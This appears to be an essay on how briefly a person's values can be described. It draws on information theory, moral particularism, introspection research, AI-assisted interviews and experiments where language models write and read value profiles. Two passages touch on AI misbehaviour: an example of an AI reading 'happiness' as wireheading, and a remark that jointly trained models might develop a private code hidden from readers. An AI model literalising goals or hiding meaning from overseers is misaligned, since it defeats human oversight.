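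If Joan answers 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions and is equally likely to say yes or no to each, a perfect record of her answers takes 1,000 bits. A description that lets a reader get 90% of them right needs at least 531 bits. The minimum is 278 bits for 80% and 119 bits for 70%. A reader with no description can get about half right by tossing a coin. The first 119 bits can therefore raise accuracy from 50% to 70%, while going from 90% to 100% takes another 469.

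These figures assume the best possible code, which no writer of English will match, but they help explain why summarizing can beat copying. Someone who copied out 400 of Joan's answers and left the reader to toss a coin for the other 600 would also reach 70% accuracy, using 400 bits. The ideal code needs less than a third of that because it spreads its errors across all the answers. Joan's real answers are also related to each other, so a statement like "she hates throwing away usable things" can cover dozens of questions at once. Experiments are needed to show how quickly accuracy rises as profiles get longer, and how much of it remains when researchers sort people into a few types.

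The shortest adequate profile depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. If all mistakes counted equally, Joan's profile would be about shopping and correspondence, but if one mistake about a ventilator matters as much as a thousand about letters, a sentence about serious illness comes near the top.

### What the reader already assumes

Shannon noticed that his guessing game was also a way of shortening a text. He wrote out only the letters that the guesser had missed and put a dash for each of the others. The guesser's identical twin, who would make exactly the same guesses, could restore the whole passage from this version by keeping the guess wherever there was a dash and using the written letter everywhere else.

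A profile can work the same way, by stating only where Joan differs from what the reader would guess. Suppose a reader who knows nothing about her guesses 90% of the 1,000 answers correctly. Correcting every mistake then takes 469 bits instead of 1,000, and halving the mistakes takes only 183. "She values honesty" therefore adds little, since most readers would assume it. "She would accept a great deal of treatment for a small chance of recovery" is more useful because many readers would have guessed the opposite.

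The writer has to know who the reader is, though, because the ideal profile of Joan for her sister would have little in common with the ideal one for a young doctor. An ordinary profile also has no dashes to mark the subjects on which Joan is typical. If it doesn't mention ventilators, the reader can't tell whether she wants what most people want or was never asked. The writer could fix this in perhaps twenty words by listing the subjects Joan was asked about, including those where she turned out to be typical.

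This helps with a well-known claim that seems to rule out short profiles, the thesis that human values are too complex for any simple description to capture. The usual measure of complexity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value*, the thesis is a major theme in Eliezer Yudkowsky's work on the dangers of advanced AI. The Alignment Forum's *Complexity of value* concludes that any simple goal proposed as all an AI needs is almost certainly wrong. LessWrong's *Complexity of value* illustrates the thesis with an attempt to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards, then, after more explanation, a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then a person living in a simulation.

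In that example, the AI shares none of the assumptions that a human listener would bring. A person told that "Joan wants her granddaughter to be happy" would not take it to mean putting a wire in the girl's brain. Specifying human values from nothing could take millions of bits, but a few sentences could still describe how Joan's values differ from her neighbour's, much as a tax code may run to thousands of pages while this year's changes fill two.

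So for a short profile to work, only the differences between individuals need to be simple, given everything the reader already knows about people. This is a much weaker claim than that human values are simple, and the complexity thesis neither supports nor contradicts it. Park and colleagues' survey results show that individuals differ a good deal, at least on questions that survey designers thought worth asking, but they don't establish whether those differences are orderly enough to describe briefly. Joan's differences will also take more words to describe if she is unusual, because the reader's guesses about her are based on other people.

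### The argument that no list of principles is enough

All this counting assumes that Joan's values have some statement, however long. Several philosophers deny it. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, argues the point for moral outlooks, taking kindness as his example:

1. A kind person can reliably tell what kindness requires in a given situation, and this ability is a form of knowledge.
2. If general principles could fully state that knowledge, each of the person's judgments would follow by deduction from a principle together with the facts of the case.
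3. However subtly someone draws up a set of rules, cases will turn up in which applying them mechanically strikes that same person as wrong, without any change of mind.
4. So no set of principles fully states what the kind person knows.

The argument depends most on its third premise. McDowell takes it from Aristotle, who held that the best generalizations about conduct are true only for the most part, and he thinks that any unprejudiced person will find it plausible. He spends most of his effort trying to remove what he regards as the prejudice, the belief that nobody can act consistently without following a rule that someone could write out. In an example he borrows from Wittgenstein, a pupil who has learned to "add 2" writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1,000, then continues with 1,004 and 1,008 and sincerely believes he is doing the same as before. Nothing in his earlier answers excluded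 this. We are confident that people will go on to 1,002 because we share a sense of what counts as doing the same, and the written rule depends on that sense too. McDowell argues that if arithmetic depends on this shared sense, we can't object to ethics for depending on it.

He also denies that a person could rank their concerns in advance for every situation. Someone who misses a party to comfort a friend in trouble need not have consulted a list that ranks friends above parties. The friend's trouble stood out as the fact that mattered, and on another evening a different fact might have stood out.

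McDowell is writing about people who judge rightly, whereas a profile only has to describe how Joan judges. The third premise still applies, because it concerns what strikes the author of the rules as wrong. But it implies only that exceptions will turn up, not how often, so a page of rules could still give Joan's answer 95% of the time. That accuracy may not hold for the cases that reach a surrogate or a hospital ethics committee, which tend to be unusual.

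Jonathan Dancy defends a more radical view in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, arguing that moral thought doesn't depend on principles at all. He starts from the claim that a fact can be a reason for something in one case and a reason against it in another. When an object looks red to Joan, she normally has a reason to think that it is red. If she believes she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red, the same experience gives her a reason to think that it is blue. Dancy claims that moral reasons behave the same way. It is usually good to do something considerate, but the fact that wiping a torturer's brow would be considerate is no reason to wipe it. Dancy thinks considerateness can be a reason in one case without being a reason in every case, so he rejects principles such as "considerateness always counts in an action's favour".

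Dancy's conclusion is worse for a reader of profiles than McDowell's. McDowell's exceptions concern what Joan would do all things considered. If Dancy is right, the reader may not even be able to tell from "She values honesty" whether honesty counts for or against an act in the case at hand.

### Patterns, exceptions and predictable strangers

A judgment can reverse repeatedly even though each reason always counts the same way. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe someone who hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person then learns that breaking the promise saved a life and judges it right, but later learns that many more people died as a result and judges it wrong again. All three verdicts follow from two fixed values, keeping promises and saving lives, if lives matter more than promises and several lives matter more than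 one. Adding up the weights of these reasons would give the same verdicts, so examples of this kind don't support Dancy. He needs cases like the torturer's brow, where considerateness itself seems to lose its force.

Some particularists hold that morality is shapeless, meaning that the actions to which a moral word applies have nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms. Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument against this is that children learn moral words from a limited number of examples and then apply them to new cases, largely in agreement with each other. They argue that this agreement would be a miracle if the examples had no pattern in common. McDowell had already drawn the opposite conclusion from the same fact. A pupil sees a few cases, hears some talk about why each was the thing to do, and then copes with new ones. McDowell thinks this becomes only more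 mysterious if we suppose that the pupil has divined a universal formula from so little. Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, defends a limited version of shapelessness against Jackson, Pettit and Smith.

The learning argument shows at most that a pattern exists, and the pattern could still be too long for a page or have no ready name in English. Examples improve a profile whichever side is right. If McDowell is right, a few of Joan's past decisions, with her reasons, can teach a reader what her principles leave out. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, a reader can work out the pattern from the same decisions. McDowell adds that examples need a hearer who can supply the "and so on", which here means a reader who shares much of Joan's sense of which cases are alike.

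Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge deny that Dancy's conclusion follows from his cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) explains that a reason can favour an action in one case and count against it in another while still following a rule. The rule "Considerateness counts in an action's favour, unless it comforts someone in the middle of a cruelty" covers the torturer. McKeever and Ridge also argue that anyone who reliably judges new situations well must be responding to a finite number of considerations, and that a finite number of conditions strengthen or cancel these in regular ways. Some critics reply that this overestimates wise people, whose skill can fail in utterly novel circumstances.

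Dancy objects that a list of exceptions doesn't state a reason. The absence of duress, for example, allows a promise to be a reason to act, but isn't itself a reason to keep the promise. This distinction matters to a theory of reasons, but someone acting for Joan only needs to know when she would keep her word. Length is a greater problem for a profile, because even a finite list can be long. Twenty considerations with ten exceptions each make 200 clauses, so a one-page profile would have room only for the exceptions that come up often or matter most.

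Hooker's defence of principles is the closest to the purpose of a profile, because it concerns predicting what a stranger will do. Besides Gerry, he imagines Patty, who makes the same promise about the harvest. The neighbour knows only their moral outlooks, and can't count on the courts or on their fear for their reputations. Gerry believes that breaking a promise always counts against an action, unless the promise was immoral or someone got it by force or fraud. Patty is a consistent particularist, so she may give her promise no weight when the time comes, and any fact could turn out to be the one that matters to her. Hooker concludes that the neighbour should deal with Gerry.

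The example suggests that principles describe some people better than others. It doesn't show that Patty is mistaken about morality, since Hooker accepts that a person can be easy to predict and still be wrong. If Joan is like Gerry, a page of principles with their main exceptions will tell a reader a lot about her values. If she is more like Patty, the writer would do better to fill the page with decisions she has made and her reasons for them, and to name someone who knows her well enough to settle the hard cases.

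## Asking people to state their own values

The easiest way to fill Joan's page is to ask her what she values. She has had sixty-eight years to find out, and a conversation takes less work than studying her past decisions. But her answer has to include her trade-off weights, and psychologists have argued for decades about whether people know their own weights.

### Do people know how they choose?

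In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson argued that people may have little or no direct access to the thinking behind their choices. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining the choice. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain such choices using common assumptions about why anyone would make them. If that is right, a person's account of their own choices is no better than a well-informed stranger's.

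Other researchers tested the weights directly by having people make a long series of judgments, using regression to estimate how much each piece of information had counted, and asking the same people how much they thought it had counted. *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, a 1979 comparison, found that the regression weights reproduced people's judgments more accurately than the stated weights did. But the two sets of predictions were close for people whose stated policy amounted to simple addition.

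Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, object that much of this early work assumed that everyone adds up weighted features, when many people take shortcuts. Their own five studies, with 1,144 American adults, allowed for shortcuts. In three of the studies, 723 people each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films. A table listed nine attributes of each option, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic for the homes, and participants had to wait seven seconds before choosing. The homes were imaginary, but the films were real, and participants later had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it afterwards.

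Participants then marked on a 100-point scale how much they had cared about each attribute. They also read descriptions of three shortcuts and rated how well each described what they had done. The shortcuts were deciding based on a single attribute, giving equal weight to every attribute that matters at all, and noticing which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. These combine into six possible methods, including one with no shortcuts. Morris and colleagues fitted all six to each person's 100 choices to estimate the person's weights and most likely method, then compared these with the person's own account.

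| Choices | Average correlation between stated and fitted weights | Information about the fitted weights contained in the stated weights | People who reported their whole method correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homes, same choices for everyone | 0.80 | 79% | 35% |
| Homes, different choices for each person | 0.86 | 81% | 36% |
| Films | 0.57 | 72% | 47% |

About half of those choosing homes had an easy task, because they decided on a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the average correlations for homes fall to 0.75 and 0.82, which are still high. People were much worse at reporting their method, although random guessing would have been right only one time in six.

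In the other two studies, 421 observers each looked through all the choices of one earlier participant and then tried to report that person's weights and method. Although the observers earned more money for greater accuracy, their correlations were lower than the original participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This is good evidence that people know more about their choices than an outsider does. Morris and colleagues concede that the choosers might have relied on private memories and theories about themselves instead of introspection. Either way, Joan can give a profile writer information that a stranger wouldn't get from watching her choose.

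The result surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the home-rental task to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by only three of them. Their average guess about the method, 36%, was almost exactly right.

Accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and none of the personal measures in the studies, including a questionnaire about self-insight, explained the variation. An interviewer therefore can't judge whether to trust Joan's weights by asking her how well she knows herself. A better test is to give her a few choices and see whether her stated weights predict what she picks.

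All of this took place under favourable conditions. The table named every attribute, the stakes were low, and people described their weights just after making 100 similar choices. But Joan has never made a choice about ventilators. The good results may not extend to all everyday choices either. In the undergraduate thesis *What You Bring to the Table* (Farber, 2026), 471 people made 27 choices between foods, and only 12.9% correctly named the attribute that mattered most to them, which is close to chance.

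### Stated weights as predictions

The 79% from the first home-rental study and the 70% of usable information that Sorensen and colleagues' written profiles preserved measure different things. Morris and colleagues compared one set of numbers with another, without a reader, a baseline or held-out answers, so their percentage doesn't measure how many decisions someone would get right using the stated weights. If Joan slightly overstates the importance of a garden, her daughter might still choose the right flat every time, or she might often choose the wrong one because most of the flats on offer are nearly tied. The researchers also supplied the nine attributes, so participants couldn't score lower by forgetting to mention one. Someone writing about Joan has to work out what the attributes are, and then describe their importance in phrases like "fairly important" instead of rating them on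 the 100-point scale the participants had.

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) did test predictions in *Assessing Metacognitive Knowledge in Subjective Decisions*. In their first study, 239 people made 14 choices, each among three imaginary homes, then said what percentage of their decision had depended on each of six attributes. They did the same a day or two later with different homes.

To estimate the weights from the choices, Cash and Oppenheimer used conjoint analysis, a technique from market research. Each home combines randomly selected levels of the attributes, say a short commute, a costly mortgage and a small garden. Because the levels vary independently, a computer can work out which ones attracted the person. It searches for a utility for each level that would make the person's actual choices likely. Fourteen choices are too few to pin down thirty utilities for one individual, so the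 model borrows from the pattern across the whole sample and adjusts it for each person. The weight of attribute $j$ is then the gap between its best and worst levels, as a percentage of all such gaps added together:

$$\text{weight}_j=100\times\frac{\max U_j-\min U_j}{\sum_i\left(\max U_i-\min U_i\right)}$$

If Joan's best and worst commutes differ by 6 units of utility and the gaps for all six attributes add up to 20, commuting has a weight of 30%. This figure depends on the range of commutes in the study. If every home had been within five minutes of her work, commuting would have had almost no weight, though Joan would hate a long journey just as much. A stated weight has the same problem, so "location matters most to her" isn't much use to a reader who doesn't know which locations she had in mind.

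The fitted weights predicted 93% of the choices in the session they came from, and the stated weights 82%. Most of that lead came from fitting the weights to the very choices they then had to predict. When Cash and Oppenheimer used the first session's weights to predict the second session's choices, the fitted weights got 83.6% right and the stated weights 81.5%. Guessing among three homes gets a third right, so the stated weights kept

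$$\frac{81.5-33.3}{83.6-33.3}\approx 96\%$$

of the gain. This is the share of the record retained, with random guessing as the baseline, and it flatters the stated weights. Most people want a cheap mortgage and a short commute, so a reader who knew nothing about the individual would do much better than a third. Both sets of predictions also relied on the choices to show which levels of each attribute the person liked, including whether they wanted a large garden or a small one. Still, a person who has just done the task can sum up the relative importance of six known attributes almost as well as a statistical model can.

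People can know how much weight they give each attribute and still be wrong about what they will enjoy. Cash and Oppenheimer had 220 people choose among three songs described only by tempo, length, decade and three other attributes, and then listen to all three. Among people without a tie for their top rating, only 40% most enjoyed the song they had picked, compared with 33% expected from guessing. Knowing their weights helped little because the six attributes left out most of what makes a song good.

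### Ratings without trade-offs

Many questionnaires ask people only to rate how important each value is. Howard, Bansback and colleagues gave one to 810 patients aged 50 and over in Canadian family practices (*Recognizing difficult trade-offs*, 2017). The patients rated statements about end-of-life care from 1 to 10, then chose one of five levels of treatment, ranging from comfort care only to every possible measure, including resuscitation.

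The ratings barely predicted which treatment patients chose. Howard and colleagues measured the association with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1, and its size ranged from 0.03 to 0.13. A tau of 0.13 means that when two patients differed both in how strongly they wanted to avoid a prolonged death and in the treatment they chose, the one with the higher rating chose less treatment about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

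One reason is that so many patients gave the highest rating. The median was 10 out of 10 for being comfortable, for having more time with family and for not having death prolonged. If half the patients give a statement a 10, the rating can't distinguish between them. Joan would probably give 10 to both comfort and time with her family, which wouldn't help the hospital decide about the ventilator.

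The ratings also seemed inconsistent. Howard and colleagues expected that patients who cared more about living as long as possible would care less about avoiding machines, but the correlation was 0.02. They also expected a negative correlation between valuing a long life and valuing comfort, but found a slight positive one of 0.08. They conclude that patients don't recognize the trade-offs. They may be right, but patients didn't have to give anything up when they answered the questionnaire, and a person can consistently want both a long life and a comfortable one. Some people also rate nearly everything highly, which raises every correlation and can hide a real conflict.

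Howard and colleagues' result is therefore weaker evidence against using values to guide treatment than it first appears. Two patients with the same values may choose differently because one believes resuscitation usually works. Some patients may not have understood the differences among the middle levels of treatment, and merging those levels raised the associations to between 0.11 and 0.29. The study also compared treatment choices with one rating at a time, whereas a reader would look at all the ratings together. Even so, ratings like these would make a poor source for a profile. Howard and colleagues suggest asking people to rank the values, divide a fixed number of points among them, or choose between packages that offer more of one value and less of another.

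### Preferences made up on the spot

Joan may also have no weights to report until somebody asks for them. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff developed the view that people often construct a preference when asked a question instead of recalling one they already had. Fischhoff titled a 1993 essay on this worry "Values elicitation: is there anything there?"

The main evidence is that people's answers depend on how the question is asked. Tversky, another psychologist, points to a large body of research in which methods that should be equivalent produced systematically different answers. For example, Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people one bet with a good chance of a modest win and another with a small chance of a large win. Many people chose the safer bet but named a higher price for the riskier one. People seem to focus on the size of the prize when naming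 a price and on the odds when choosing. A profile writer who asked only one of these questions would confidently record a preference that the other would have reversed.

There is also evidence that stated values can be stable. Howard and colleagues cite research in which most patients kept the same preferences about end-of-life care over time, especially those who had completed an advance directive. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study, the weights people stated were more consistent across the two occasions than the weights inferred from their choices, with average correlations of 0.76 and 0.47 respectively. Memory may explain some of the consistency in the stated weights, since people had answered the same questions only a day or two before.

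Li and colleagues checked whether a conversation with a language model changes what people want. Participants either chatted with the model or spent a few minutes writing about their preferences, then answered the same test questions. About the same proportion of each group said yes to each question. This makes a large shift in one direction unlikely, but some people could have shifted toward yes and others toward no without changing the proportions.

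The two views probably apply to different kinds of questions. Joan has been deciding what to do with leftovers for fifty years, so she has an answer ready. She may never have wondered what chance of recovery would justify two weeks on a ventilator, and the first number she gives will depend heavily on how the interviewer worded the question. The interviewer can address this by asking in two different ways. If she gives the same answer both times, the writer can record it with some confidence. If she doesn't, she can compare the two answers and decide which she stands by, or the writer can record that she is undecided.

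### What each method yields for the person's time

An interviewer with ten minutes to ask Joan about her values could use several methods. We can easily calculate the most information each method could collect in that time. We roughly guess that a rating or a portrait takes ten seconds, a choice among three homes takes fifteen seconds, and putting ten values in order takes two minutes.

| Method | Limit in bits | Minutes | Bits per minute |
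|---|---|---|---|
| Rating ten values from 1 to 10 | 33 | 1.7 | 20 |
| Ranking ten values | 22 | 2 | 11 |
| Fourteen choices among three homes | 22 | 3.5 | 6 |
| Schwartz's questionnaire, 57 portraits | 147 | 9.5 | 16 |

Importance ratings have the highest limit, but Howard and colleagues' results show why that limit is misleading. A rating from 1 to 10 carries 3.3 bits only if people use all ten numbers equally often. If half of them answer 10 and the rest split evenly between 8 and 9, it carries 1.5 bits, and some of that reflects how people use rating scales. Rankings avoid both problems because only one value can come first, but they don't show how much more one value matters than another. Joan's ranking would look the same whether she valued family slightly more than honesty or so much more that she would never choose honesty over family.

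Forced choices are slow, but each answer gives direct evidence of how a person makes a trade-off. They work better for decisions with a few known attributes, such as choosing a home or a medical treatment, than for a whole life. People who make too many of them may also get tired and start deciding based on a single attribute. Cash and Oppenheimer suspect this happened in older studies with more than 100 judgments.

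Schwartz's questionnaire is better for covering a whole life. It has three portraits for each of its 19 values, so one careless answer has a limited effect, and everyone gets the same questions, so Joan's answers can be compared with other people's. The European Social Survey, a large international poll, uses a version with 21 portraits that covers ten values in a few minutes, but it measures most of them with only two portraits each. Both versions show how Joan ranks her values in general, but not how much of one she would give up for another, or whether the ranking changes when her brother is in trouble.

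People can spend as long as they like on a free description, and it is the only one of these methods in which Joan could mention something the interviewer hadn't thought of. Li and colleagues compared such paragraphs with interviews in a study of 388 people, some of whom only labelled example articles. Each person had at most five minutes. In the interviews, GPT-4, a language model that was advanced in 2023, asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or invented examples for the person to judge. The same model then used the paragraph or the transcript to predict the person's answers to test questions. These covered which articles the person would read, when they thought it acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they would accept as valid.

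Li and colleagues recorded every minute how much probability the model gave to the person's real answers, so their results measure yield per minute. The interviews did better than the paragraphs in seven of ten comparisons over the whole period, and in six of ten by the end. Yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs in every task, though the study was too small to be conclusive about the moral one. People generally found answering questions less tiring than writing. On email addresses, the model predicted answers slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information about the person. One participant wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". The participant had stated a rule without thinking of the exceptions, and an invented example would have revealed one.

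Current models would presumably ask better questions than GPT-4 did, but they would also infer more from a paragraph, so the gap might have widened or narrowed. Park and colleagues later compared self-written paragraphs with much longer interviews.

### Choosing the next question

An interviewer can save time by asking only about what earlier answers leave open. *VISTA* (2026) describes a system that does this with survey questions. The system keeps a range of guesses about a user's values and draws 64 possible versions of the user from it. For each remaining question, it estimates how much the answer would help predict the answers it will eventually need. It asks the most helpful question, updates its guesses and repeats. The number of questions can vary between users, and some may need only a few.

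Suppose an interviewer thinks Joan is equally likely to accept almost any treatment for a small chance of recovery or to put comfort first, and people of either kind give the answer expected of them 90% of the time. Asking whether she would have chemotherapy with a one-in-ten chance of success then provides 0.53 bits about which kind of person she is and 0.32 bits about her answer on the ventilator. Asking whether she prefers the town or the country might provide a full bit about Joan but nothing about the ventilator. A system designed to learn as much as possible about her would ask about town or country, but *VISTA* selects questions by how much they add to the predictions, so it would ask about chemotherapy.

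This method works only if the designer knows which predictions matter. An interviewer preparing a profile for whatever may come up doesn't know this, and could easily spend all ten minutes on the topics that are most predictably useful.

*GUIDE* has a language model conduct the conversation while a separate mathematical model tracks the person's weights and selects the questions. It starts with assumptions drawn from data about the available options, so it can make sensible recommendations before it has learned much about the person. In tests on choosing investments, it made better recommendations after a few questions than earlier methods or a language model alone, but the investors were simulated. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people well enough to test interviews about articles and email addresses, but not about moral questions, so success with simulated investors is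 weak evidence that an interviewer would learn much about Joan's values.

### Values cards

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) think that words like "honesty" and "family" are too vague to guide anyone, and suggest asking what a person pays attention to when making a choice. Their interviewer, again GPT-4, asks for the criteria a participant uses. If the participant answers with a slogan, it asks what good thing the slogan is meant to protect, or asks for a story about a time the participant lived by it. If the participant can't think of one, it asks about someone they admire.

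The interviewer then drops criteria that are only practical. For example, when Joan picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, she wants it to be open that evening and quiet enough for a real conversation. The interviewer keeps only the second criterion, because it reflects something she cherishes. The result is a values card that the participant can edit, with a title, a one- or two-sentence summary and a short list of things to attend to.

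Klingefjord and colleagues show three cards that could all be called honesty. "Epistemic Humility" is about attending to doubts about one's own claims. "Honest Exchange" is about noticing how one's words could mislead and inviting the other person's view. "Embodied Authenticity" is about whether one's words fit one's inner sense of truth, even when speaking up is hard. If Joan's honesty is of this last kind, keeping her brother's secret will feel wrong to her every time she calls her mother. A reader would learn that from the card but not from "She values honesty". The card still wouldn't settle whether she should keep the secret, because it leaves out how much discomfort she would bear for her brother's sake.

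In a trial with 500 Americans, participants said what a chatbot should consider when answering one of three questions, about abortion, a disobedient child or the weapons used in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Of the participants, 97% ended up with a card stating their values, and 89.1% felt well represented. The median time was 15 minutes, including judging other people's cards. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted values for training such a chatbot, so they didn't test whether a card helps anyone predict its author's choices.

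The cards may distinguish people less well than their detailed wording suggests. After merging duplicates, Klingefjord and colleagues had 85 values from the 500 participants. Knowing which of 85 cards belongs to Joan provides at most 6.4 bits of information, about as much as knowing the order of five values, although the merging may have removed wording that was particular to her. Participants were also just as likely to endorse cards written for a different question (38.3%) as cards written for their own (38.2%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the cards apply to new situations, which a profile needs. But the result would be the same if many of the cards expressed values almost anyone would agree with.

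### Making "She dislikes waste" usable

Suppose an interviewer has ten minutes to improve one sentence of Joan's profile, "She dislikes waste". Each of the methods above can supply part of what that sentence lacks.

The interviewer begins as Klingefjord and colleagues would, by asking Joan what she notices when something strikes her as wasteful. She talks about food in the bin and furniture on the pavement that someone could still use, which already rules out many misreadings. The interviewer then looks for a trade-off by asking how long she would drive to give away an old chair instead of leaving it at the dump. She would drive ten minutes or, at a stretch, twenty, but she thinks an hour is silly.

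Then the interviewer looks for exceptions, by inventing cases as GPT-4 did for Li and colleagues. Would she refuse an expensive treatment that probably wouldn't work? Joan is surprised that anyone would call that waste. So the interviewer asks about two weeks on a ventilator, with an even chance that she would recover enough to recognize her granddaughter. She would accept it. She would refuse at one chance in a hundred, accept at one in ten, and accept at one in twenty after some thought. The sentence can now read:

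"She hates throwing away food and usable things, and would drive twenty minutes, but not an hour, to give away an old chair. She does not apply this concern about waste to medical care, and would accept two weeks on a ventilator for a one-in-twenty chance of recognizing her granddaughter again."

This entry is much longer than the original, so a page has room for only about ten like it. The interviewer should use that space for values that a reader is likely to misunderstand or that bear on serious decisions. For a decision about selling a car, "She values honesty" may be enough without more detail.

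The one-in-twenty figure needs another check, because Joan may have formed it during the conversation. The interviewer began with an even chance, and accepting that may have made Joan readier to accept worse odds. On another day, the interviewer could begin at one in a hundred and work up. If Joan first accepts at one in five, the profile should give the range, "between one in five and one in twenty". Her doctor could still act on that range if her chance were one in three.

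## Writing a profile from a person's past choices

An interview takes Joan's time, and it covers only what she thinks to mention or the interviewer thinks to ask. But she has made choices for decades, and some of them are already recorded. A program could write her profile from those records without asking her anything.

Sorensen and colleagues use two language models to turn a person's past choices into a profile and predict new choices from it. If a person named Joan had marked forty online comments as hateful or acceptable, the first model would turn her answers into a list of values, and the second would use only that list to predict how she would mark new comments. Computer scientists call such a pair an autoencoder, and here the compressed version of Joan's answers is written in English.

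Sorensen and colleagues told their writer model to list general values or beliefs, and allowed it to speculate as long as the list was exhaustive. They trained only the reader model. Training both models together might have led them to develop a private code in which, for example, "values tradition" meant "dislikes swearing", so the profile would no longer have described the person.

### Six sets of ratings

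Four of the six datasets are large. OpinionQA contains about 10,000 Americans' answers to a 77-question survey. In another, 864 people judged whether comments were hate speech, and in DICES, 160 people judged whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. The fourth, ValuePrism, contains moral judgments, and each of its "raters" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person. The two small datasets cover British political opinions and people's preferences between chatbot replies.

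Sorensen and colleagues trained a separate reader for each kind of information about a person and repeated their half-and-half split of the raters five times. The table shows how often each reader predicted correctly and how much of the usable information in the raw ratings (measured by the drop in log loss) the profile kept.

| Dataset | No information | Demographics | Profile | Raw ratings | Usable information kept |
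|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 52.0% | 61.0% | 60.3% | 62.3% | 74% |
| Hate speech | 70.5% | 70.7% | 74.8% | 76.3% | 76% |
| DICES | 71.8% | 71.6% | 75.7% | 77.0% | 71% |
| ValuePrism | 59.2% | none | 77.3% | 77.9% | 94% |

Demographics were nearly useless for predicting judgments of hate speech and toxicity. They beat profiles only on OpinionQA, where they included party and ideology, so the reader was partly using some political opinions to predict others. With both the demographics and the profile, the reader did as well on that survey as with the raw answers.

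The 94% figure for ValuePrism is the least relevant to Joan, because the writer had to recognize one value from the judgments that follow from it, while a person acts on many values at once.

Another way to judge a profile is to count how many raw ratings would help the reader as much. On OpinionQA, a profile helped as much as eight of the person's actual answers. On hate speech and DICES, it helped as much as between four and eight ratings. If Joan's page has room for eight well-chosen decisions, they might help a reader as much as a list of her values.

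The figure of over 70% may also overstate how well the profiles did. The study's main text says that the profiles and the raw ratings drew on the same evidence. But according to the notes on method, the writer saw every rating set aside for it, while the reader saw at most 32 of them, or 16 on DICES. People in DICES rated about 400 conversations each, so the writer would have had around 200 ratings on average. If that is right, the 71% compares a summary of about 200 ratings with 16 raw ones, and the profile might have done much worse against all 200.

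The quality of the profiles depended heavily on which model wrote them. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a large Google model, wrote the profiles in the table. When two smaller models wrote the DICES profiles from the same ratings, the reader did worse than it did with no information. The problem arose in turning the ratings into text, so asking people for more ratings wouldn't have been the obvious fix.

Results on the small datasets are too noisy to learn much from. On the chatbot preferences, profiles appeared to keep 220% of the usable information, because the raw choices helped the reader so little that the ratio's denominator was close to zero.

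Sorensen and colleagues also checked whether the trained reader was using the ordinary meaning of the profiles. They gave an untrained model two profiles and two sets of predictions and asked it to match them. It was right 80 to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% by chance. They picked pairs of profiles that led to very different predictions, so the test doesn't show that subtle differences in wording have the effect a person would expect.

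### How much of a profile is personal

A profile written about one person may mostly describe a type of person. To test this, Sorensen and colleagues replaced individual profiles with a few shared ones. They picked 100 profiles at random and had the reader predict everyone's known ratings from each. They then searched for the set of two, four or eight profiles that worked best when each person got the one that best fit their ratings. They assigned new people to groups the same way, using ratings those people had already made.

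| Dataset | Two shared profiles | Four | Eight | Individual profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA | 56% | 69% | 77% | 74% |
| DICES | 60% | 88% | 93% | 71% |
| Hate speech | −5% | 37% | 46% | 76% |
| ValuePrism | 0% | 20% | 23% | 94% |

These are again shares of the raw ratings' usable information. (The main text of the study gives 51% for two shared profiles on OpinionQA, while its detailed results give 56%.)

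On OpinionQA and DICES, knowing which of two groups a person belonged to, which takes one bit, gave the reader more than half of what the reader could learn from the raw ratings. The OpinionQA groups were largely political, with one almost entirely self-described conservatives and the other mostly liberals. The DICES groups differed in how readily people found a conversation toxic, and when there were four groups, they cut across age, gender, race, education and country.

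Surprisingly, eight shared profiles did better on DICES than profiles written for each individual. One likely reason is that each person's shared profile was chosen because it helped the reader predict their known ratings better than the alternatives did, whereas nobody checked an individual profile against the ratings it came from. The researchers also trained a new reader on the shared profiles. Because there were only eight, it could learn how people in each group actually answered, regardless of the profile's wording.

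In DICES, the raw ratings still beat the eight groups, and they might have beaten them by more if the reader had seen more than 16 ratings. So the ratings do reflect some of people's individual views on toxicity, but the writer didn't manage to put those views into words.

Individual profiles most clearly captured more than a person's type for hate speech. The eight groups provided about 60% of the usable information in those profiles, so the rest came from more particular traits, such as tolerating profanity but not stereotypes. Grouping also worked poorly for ValuePrism, which is unsurprising because its raters are thousands of different values, too many for eight descriptions to cover.

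If people's views on a subject differ mainly along one dimension, as views on toxicity seem to, a phrase like "not easily offended" may convey most of what a full page would about Joan's views. The writer can't know in advance whether this is true of medical care or family loyalty. To find out, someone would have to collect many people's choices on those subjects and try the same grouping.

### Testing each principle against the record

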